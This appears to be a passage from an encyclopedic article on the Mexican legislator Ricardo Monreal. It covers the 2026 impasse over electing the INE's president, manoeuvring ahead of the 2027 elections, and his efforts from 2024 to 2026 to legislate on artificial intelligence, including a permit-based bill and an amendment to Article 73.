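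Instead it failed in the Chamber that month because the allies withheld the votes it needed for a two-thirds majority. The government turned to a narrower package, which the press again called Plan B. The Senate debated it on 25 March, and Proceso reported that Saúl Monreal and the opposition senator Lilly Téllez shouted insults at each other during the session.

### Choosing a new president for the INE

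Guadalupe Taddei, who had led the INE since 2023, left office on 26 October 2026. Núñez (2026) reported in *Desacuerdos frenan convocatoria para presidente del INE* that she had resigned after the announcement of a corruption investigation and faced accusations of awarding contracts worth millions to a company close to her. On 27 October, Blanca Yassahara Cruz García took the oath as provisional president, according to *INE sesiona para formalizar a presidenta interina* (Ponce, Zepeda and Dávila, 2026).

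The Chamber elects the INE's president by a two-thirds vote, after issuing a public call for candidates and having a technical committee evaluate them. Monreal initially expected to hold the vote on 6 or 7 December (Izquierdo, 2026, *Cámara de Diputados perfila relevo en el INE*). In early November he said he hoped to issue the call on the 12th, but he wanted every party to agree. "The route is unanimity", he said (Arellano, 2026, *El jueves, convocatoria para presidencia del INE*). He feared that people would question a president chosen only by the coalition's two thirds.

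Rubén Moreira, the PRI's coordinator, announced on 10 November that his party would vote against the call because it distrusted the INE. Monreal dropped the date that evening. He mentioned the debate on the 2027 budget and disagreements with the PRI, the PAN and Citizens' Movement, and promised only to finish before the session ended on 15 December.

On 18 November the PAN took the Jucopo to the electoral tribunal, asking the judges to order the Chamber to issue the call, form the technical committee and set the rules. The PAN's coordinator, Elías Lixa, said political differences did not excuse delaying a constitutional duty.

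Monreal asked the tribunal to dismiss the case. The constitution requires the Chamber to act in the shortest possible time, which he took to mean the time needed for an informed choice, as long as the INE could keep working. Arellano (2026) reported in *Cámara pide al TEPJF desechar juicio del PAN* that Monreal asked the judges to weigh six factors, including the complexity of the process and the deputies' workload. In his view, the allegations against Taddei had also made agreement harder. He wrote in his submission, quoted in Cuarto Poder's *Niegan retraso en convocatoria para renovación del INE*, that the INE still had ten of its eleven council members.

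This argument is reasonable for a short delay but less convincing for one that could last into an election year. Monreal had enough votes to end the delay, since the coalition had grown to 365 deputies and could elect a president without the opposition, as Arellano (2026) noted in *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría*. If the deputies could not agree, they could draw lots, which is how Taddei had got the post.

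Morena blamed the PAN for the delay and said the lawsuit was making agreement harder. But Monreal had abandoned the date he had set eight days before the PAN sued. That month he also ruled out using Morena's majority for the time being, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Monreal descarta por ahora recurrir a mayoría de Morena*, but on another occasion he called using it normal in any democracy, according to the same newspaper's *Monreal defiende que Morena ejerza su mayoría en el Congreso*.

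*Morena esperará resolución de TEPJF para convocatoria presidencial de INE* (Núñez, 2026) reports that by 24 November most of Monreal's deputies wanted to wait for the tribunal's ruling, which could take a month. Monreal acknowledged that waiting would probably push the call into an extraordinary session in January 2027. Cuarto Poder's *El miércoles definirán convocatoria del INE* quotes him as saying the deputies could have finished in December "if politics had been exhausted".

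### Preparing for 2027

Mexico will elect a new Chamber and 17 governors in 2027, and the three allied parties have been arguing over candidates. In November Monreal told them to calm down and stop quarrelling in public, as Castellanos (2026) reported in *"Serénense", Monreal llama a frenar pleitos por candidaturas 2027*.

On 4 December Monreal asked Morena to show contenders the results of the polls it uses to choose its municipal and district coordinators, and to keep the Greens and the Labor Party informed so that nobody would leave the alliance. Arellano (2026) also reports, in *Pide a Morena transparentar encuestas y cuidar alianzas*, that Monreal still had four or five pieces of legislation to finish before the session closed, including Sheinbaum's bills on airports and civil aviation. He had made a similar demand about polls in 2017.

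Monreal's plans have changed, and in early October he announced that he had not registered for Morena's internal selection of candidates for deputy and left his future to the party. He said that he was not indispensable, and that if Morena had no further place for him in the leadership of its deputies, he would teach and write full time and would not join another party or found an association, according to Arellano (2026), in *Ricardo Monreal descarta buscar reelección como diputado guinda*.

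By 3 December he was discussing another term with Ariadna Montiel, Morena's national president, and Citlalli Hernández, head of its elections commission. He said he would announce his decision soon. The two statements are compatible, since in October he had left the choice to the party, but not registering also spared him an open contest.

Núñez reported that Morena will poll voters in the districts of deputies who want to seek re-election and will not let deputies with poor ratings run again. Monreal entered the Chamber from the party list, so he has no district. The 2025 nepotism reform also bans immediate re-election from 2030, so 2027 is the last election in which a sitting deputy can win a consecutive term.

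## Artificial intelligence in his legislative work, 2024 to 2026

Monreal called for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) well before he wrote one. As a senator, he said at a press conference in Nuevo León that Congress had to legislate on information technology, AI, cybersecurity, digital platforms and robotics because these challenges had already arrived. Vocero's report is undated, but he also took questions about reforming the INE and about the state's water shortage, which suggests mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. He said the Senate planned to pass a package of technology bills during its recess, and he singled out digital justice and working from home.

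A constitutional obstacle came up the following year, because AI is not among the subjects on which Article 73 of the constitution allows the federal Congress to legislate. MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023) describes a proposal by a group of senators to add AI, cybersecurity and "neurorights", which protect people's brain data and mental privacy. Monreal's first bill went ahead without such an amendment.

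### The Senate bill of February 2024

Monreal presented his Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence in late February 2024. Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues (2024) give the date as Tuesday 27 February in *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico*, a note for clients of the law firm Basham. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence, including AI authority governance* gives it as 28 February.

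Under the bill, anyone who wanted to offer an AI system in Mexico would have needed permission from the IFT, the telecommunications regulator, even if the system was free. The IFT would also have supervised providers and settled disputes, with advice from a new National Artificial Intelligence Commission made up of scientists. The bill set different rules for systems of unacceptable, high and low risk. It covered foreign companies that offered services in Mexico or whose systems produced information used there. Companies that broke the law risked fines of up to 10% of their annual income.

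Athié Cervantes and colleagues thought that the bill drew heavily on a Chilean proposal and on the European Union's AI Act, which was then close to adoption. Its risk classes and foreign reach resemble the European text, but its permit requirement does not. Most AI systems in the EU need no advance permission, and the makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance before selling them. As the lawyers described it, Monreal's rule had no exception for small or harmless products, so a student giving away a homework program would have had to apply to the IFT, just as Google would. The maximum fine was also higher than the EU's top rate of 7% of worldwide turnover.

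The lawyers criticized the bill only mildly, saying that a system based on permits and fines could significantly affect the development and sale of AI in Mexico. A more basic practical problem was that the IFT would have had to examine a very large number of products, many of which change every few weeks. The choice of regulator was also odd, because López Obrador had asked Congress on 5 February to abolish the IFT, three weeks before the leader of his own senators proposed giving it this large new job.

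The Senate never passed the bill. The legislature ended in August, and the abolition of the IFT then removed the regulator the bill relied on. Anyone reviving the bill would have to choose a new regulator and decide how independent of the government it should be.

### Why he turned to the constitution

Under Article 124 of the constitution, any power not expressly granted to federal authorities belongs to the states. A federal law on a subject missing from Article 73 can therefore be challenged in court. A third of the members of either chamber can ask the Supreme Court to annul it. Companies and individuals can also seek an *amparo*, a court order that protects them from laws or official acts that violate their rights.

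Monreal set out this problem in a second bill, which he filed as a deputy on 19 February 2025 and which the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) printed in full. He went through the three parts of Article 73 that come closest to AI and found each too narrow:

- Section X covers commerce, so Congress could use it to regulate the buying and selling of AI but little else.
- Section XVII covers information and communication technologies. Monreal accepted that AI is one, but argued that it is also more than that, because it can make decisions and act autonomously.
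- Section XXIX-F covers science, technology and innovation, but deals mainly with investment, technology transfer and the national science system.

He concluded that the courts might strike down an AI law that Congress passed without first changing Article 73. If he was right, his own bill of the year before had the same defect. He does not mention that bill in the new one, but his notes suggest that he saw the difficulty early, since they record that he or his staff consulted sources for the argument between 5 and 7 August 2024, before he took his seat in the Chamber. (The sources are uneven. For a definition of AI, the bill relies on the website of Repsol, a Spanish oil company.)

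The argument shows a legal risk, but not that Congress lacked the power. AI systems are software, and a court could well decide that "information and communication technologies" already covers them. Section XXXII, which Monreal doesn't discuss, also lets Congress pass whatever laws it needs to make its other powers effective. Still, a company facing a fine of a tenth of its income would have good reason to challenge Congress's power in court, and an amendment would settle the question in advance.

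### Two words in section XVII

The amendment itself is very short. It adds "inteligencia artificial" to the list of subjects in section XVII and leaves the rest of the section alone:

| | Spanish text | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "tecnologías de la información y la comunicación, radiodifusión, telecomunicaciones" | information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications |
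| After | "tecnologías de la información y la comunicación, **inteligencia artificial**, radiodifusión, telecomunicaciones" | information and communication technologies, **artificial intelligence**, broadcasting, telecommunications |

Once the amendment took effect, Congress would have 90 days to adjust existing laws and 180 days to pass a General Law on the Use of Artificial Intelligence. The order is strange because Congress would have to adjust other laws up to three months before the main law existed. The bill sets no penalty for missing either deadline. In his reasons for the bill, Monreal also promised an open dialogue with specialists and the public, but he left this out of the decree.

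Monreal asked for a general law, which binds the federation, the states and the municipalities and divides tasks among them, and he chose section XVII for it. That section is an awkward place for a general law because it lists subjects for federal legislation and gives the states no part in them. Section XXIX-F, by contrast, requires Congress to set out how the levels of government will coordinate.

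Nine months earlier, in May 2024, PRD deputy Jesús Alberto Velázquez Flores had dealt with this better by proposing to let Congress pass AI laws that set the basis for federal, state and municipal action (Cámara de Diputados, *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes*, 2024). Imelda Sanmiguel, a PAN senator in the present legislature, chose the same section as Monreal for her bill (Sanmiguel Sánchez, *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto*).

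The Chamber sent Monreal's bill to its committee on constitutional points. Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025), a routine check by the Chamber's staff, found that the bill generally met the formal requirements but advised him to list every section of Article 73 he meant to keep. His list had stopped at section XXXI, leaving out the last section.

Monreal wanted a law mostly for economic reasons. He cited a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. He wanted Mexico to develop its own technology and depend less on foreign products, which he called "technological sovereignty". The dangers he listed were discrimination by algorithms, job losses, and threats to privacy and security.

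### A bill that nobody opposed and nobody moved

The amendment did not move forward, probably because AI was not a priority for the government, which was then using its majority to pass the reforms that López Obrador had left and Sheinbaum's own. Resistance from the opposition seems an unlikely cause, since a PAN senator wanted to change the same section and the PRD had already proposed something similar. Monreal's coalition also had enough votes in the Chamber, and he controlled its agenda.

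Morena's deputies did not agree either on whether to amend Article 73 of the constitution before passing an AI law. The Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) of 30 April 2025 lists a bill for a federal law on the "ethical, sovereign and inclusive" development of AI, signed by Gabriela Jiménez, the deputy leader of Monreal's group, and other Morena deputies. Jiménez proposed it ten weeks after Monreal had warned that the courts might annul such a law unless Article 73 was amended.

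Senators were drafting their own bills. In February 2026 Karina Ruiz of Morena proposed a national AI law, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026), in which she called AI one of the fundamental pillars of development. El Cronista describes a Senate proposal that followed ten months of consultation with experts and classified offences as minor, serious or very serious. The very serious offences included using AI to manipulate people's thinking or their votes for undemocratic ends, and operating autonomous systems capable of causing people grave harm.

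Monreal's 2024 bill would have made companies ask permission before offering any AI product, while the senators concentrated on punishing particular uses. The senators' approach is easier to run because the authorities don't have to examine every harmless program, but it does less to stop a dangerous system before someone uses it.

### His book and his column

In February 2026, Monreal published a video made with AI in which he said that the time had come to legislate and "adapt to artificial intelligence" (24 Horas, 2026). He told politicians that they now needed to know about AI to communicate with people, and he used the video to promote his book, *Hacia una ley de inteligencia artificial en México* ("Towards an artificial intelligence law in Mexico").

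In *Regulación*, a column of 13 July for El Universal, Monreal Ávila (2026) restated the book's main argument. He began with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he read as more an exercise in ethics than an engineering manual. He called regulation more a compass than a brake, and wrote that without rules, technology may concentrate power in a few hands and worsen inequality.

He rejects the idea that a country has to choose between innovation and regulation. He argues that the societies that gained most from earlier technological revolutions built institutions that gave people certainty and protected their rights, and that companies innovate more when they know the law. He gives no examples. Clear rules can help investors, depending on what the rules require. His 2024 bill, which required a permit for every AI product, would have given companies certainty but also burdened them heavily.

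In the column, Monreal points out that if an institution uses an AI system to help make decisions about people without disclosing how it works, nobody can find out whether it discriminates. He also worries about fraud and fake videos, and wants to require transparency about where content comes from. He thinks that AI could bring medical care to more people and improve teaching and government, but that the benefits will reach everyone only if the rules put the public interest first.

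Monreal writes several times about who holds power. He says that whoever controls the data, the algorithms and the digital infrastructure has an influence that seemed unthinkable a few decades ago. He is referring to the owners of technology, but the same worry applies to governments, and his coalition had voted to end the autonomy of the regulators that might have checked the Mexican government.

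### Labelling AI in election campaigns

The first AI rule to reach a vote in the Chamber was part of Sheinbaum's electoral reform. In January 2026 she announced that the reform would cover AI in political campaigns, with fines for misuse. 24 Horas quoted her as saying it was important for people to know "if something is produced with AI". The same report cited Daniela Rojas of the Eon Institute, who said the institute had detected 44 cases in the 2024 elections of people using AI to discredit candidates or distort what they said.

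Such a labelling rule works best on parties and candidates, whom the INE can identify and fine. It would be less effective against anonymous accounts, which are hard to trace and have no reason to label a fake. Sheinbaum's rule failed with the rest of the reform, which the Chamber dealt with on 11 March, according to Juárez Gámiz (2026), *Entre consultas, reducción de tiempos y lo irregulable*.

### A priority at last, July to September 2026

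AI returned to the agenda in July, when Sheinbaum called for a national debate on regulating it. Monreal praised her position in his 13 July column. On 21 July he announced that AI would be one of the priorities of the session that opened on 1 September. In *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*, Vázquez (2026) reports that he wanted a law that protected rights and encouraged innovation, and that he considered the subject urgent.

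Others quickly took it up. Kenia López Rabadán, the PAN deputy who was then president of the Chamber, asked for a debate in the same session and was particularly concerned about children's use of AI (Tribuna's *Kenia López Rabadán pide regular el uso de Inteligencia Artificial en menores* (2026)). Claudia Rivera Vivanco, a Morena deputy, urged her colleagues to start committee work on a bill she had proposed a few weeks before. Her bill emphasised privacy, transparency and measures against corruption, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*.

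On 28 July Monreal told reporters, "I would say we are late". He said that Congress should already have been legislating on AI and digital platforms, and that none of the bills so far, including one of his own, had made progress. He was speaking during a public dispute over undergraduate admissions at UNAM (Díaz, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal llama a acelerar la regulación de la inteligencia artificial*). He reminded the reporters that he had warned that Congress would have to deal with the subject. His record supports that, but he had led one chamber or the other for most of the time since his warning, and few people had been better placed to put an AI bill to a vote.

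Jiménez filed a new constitutional amendment on 6 August with the Permanent Commission, the body of deputies and senators that sits between sessions. It would let Congress pass laws on "the use and implementation" of AI systems (Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026)). She had thus come to share Monreal's view that the constitution had to change first, but she filed her own text.

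Jiménez's reasons were stronger than Monreal's had been, because states had begun passing their own AI laws. Reyes, in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven that had done so since 2024: the State of Mexico, Sinaloa, Querétaro, Michoacán, Oaxaca, Jalisco and San Luis Potosí. Jiménez warned that Mexico was heading for 32 separate systems, one for each state and the capital. A company offering the same product across the country might have to follow 32 sets of rules.

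Jiménez also drew on a Supreme Court case about copyright and AI, Direct Amparo 6/2025. The Court had observed that no Mexican legal instrument specifies whether companies may train AI on protected works, or who owns inventions made with AI's help. This is useful evidence that the law has gaps, though Congress could probably fill some of them by amending the copyright and patent laws rather than Article 73.

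Her plan gives the states a larger role than Monreal's did. After the amendment passed, Congress would ask the state legislatures for opinions and proposals before writing the AI law. She presented federal power as an alliance with the legislatures rather than a replacement for them. Giving them this role may make the amendment easier to pass, since a majority of them must approve it.

Monreal's deputies would support Sheinbaum's call for AI rules once the constitutional reform had passed, according to the summary of La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), published on 14 September. His promise therefore depended on an amendment that Congress had yet to approve, although the article's headline suggests that the Chamber had already recognised the regulation of AI in politics.

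Sheinbaum was less sure about the timing. She said the same day that regulating social media and AI was "a pending discussion", but that the electoral period had begun and she would have to ask her legal counsel, Luisa María Alcalde, whether Congress could still act. Article 105 of the constitution requires electoral laws to be in place at least 90 days before an electoral process begins and forbids fundamental changes during it, which makes new campaign rules for 2027 doubtful. The article would not stop Congress from passing a general AI law that did not cover elections.

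Gómez (2026), in *Regulación de redes sociales e inteligencia artificial, discusión pendiente*, also reports that Sheinbaum complained about the opposition's use of social media to influence voters, about bots and fake news, and about campaigns that reach further with more money. Paid manipulation is a real problem, and Monreal had raised it too. But when a president mainly blames her opponents for it, they have grounds to fear that she will use the rules against them. An independent regulator would have eased that fear.

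As of 24 September, Sheinbaum was still calling for a debate with experts and citizens, and she opposed banning AI in Mexico (Uribe (2026), *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*). On 4 December, near the end of the session in which Monreal had promised to make AI a priority, the unfinished bills Arellano named did not include one on AI.
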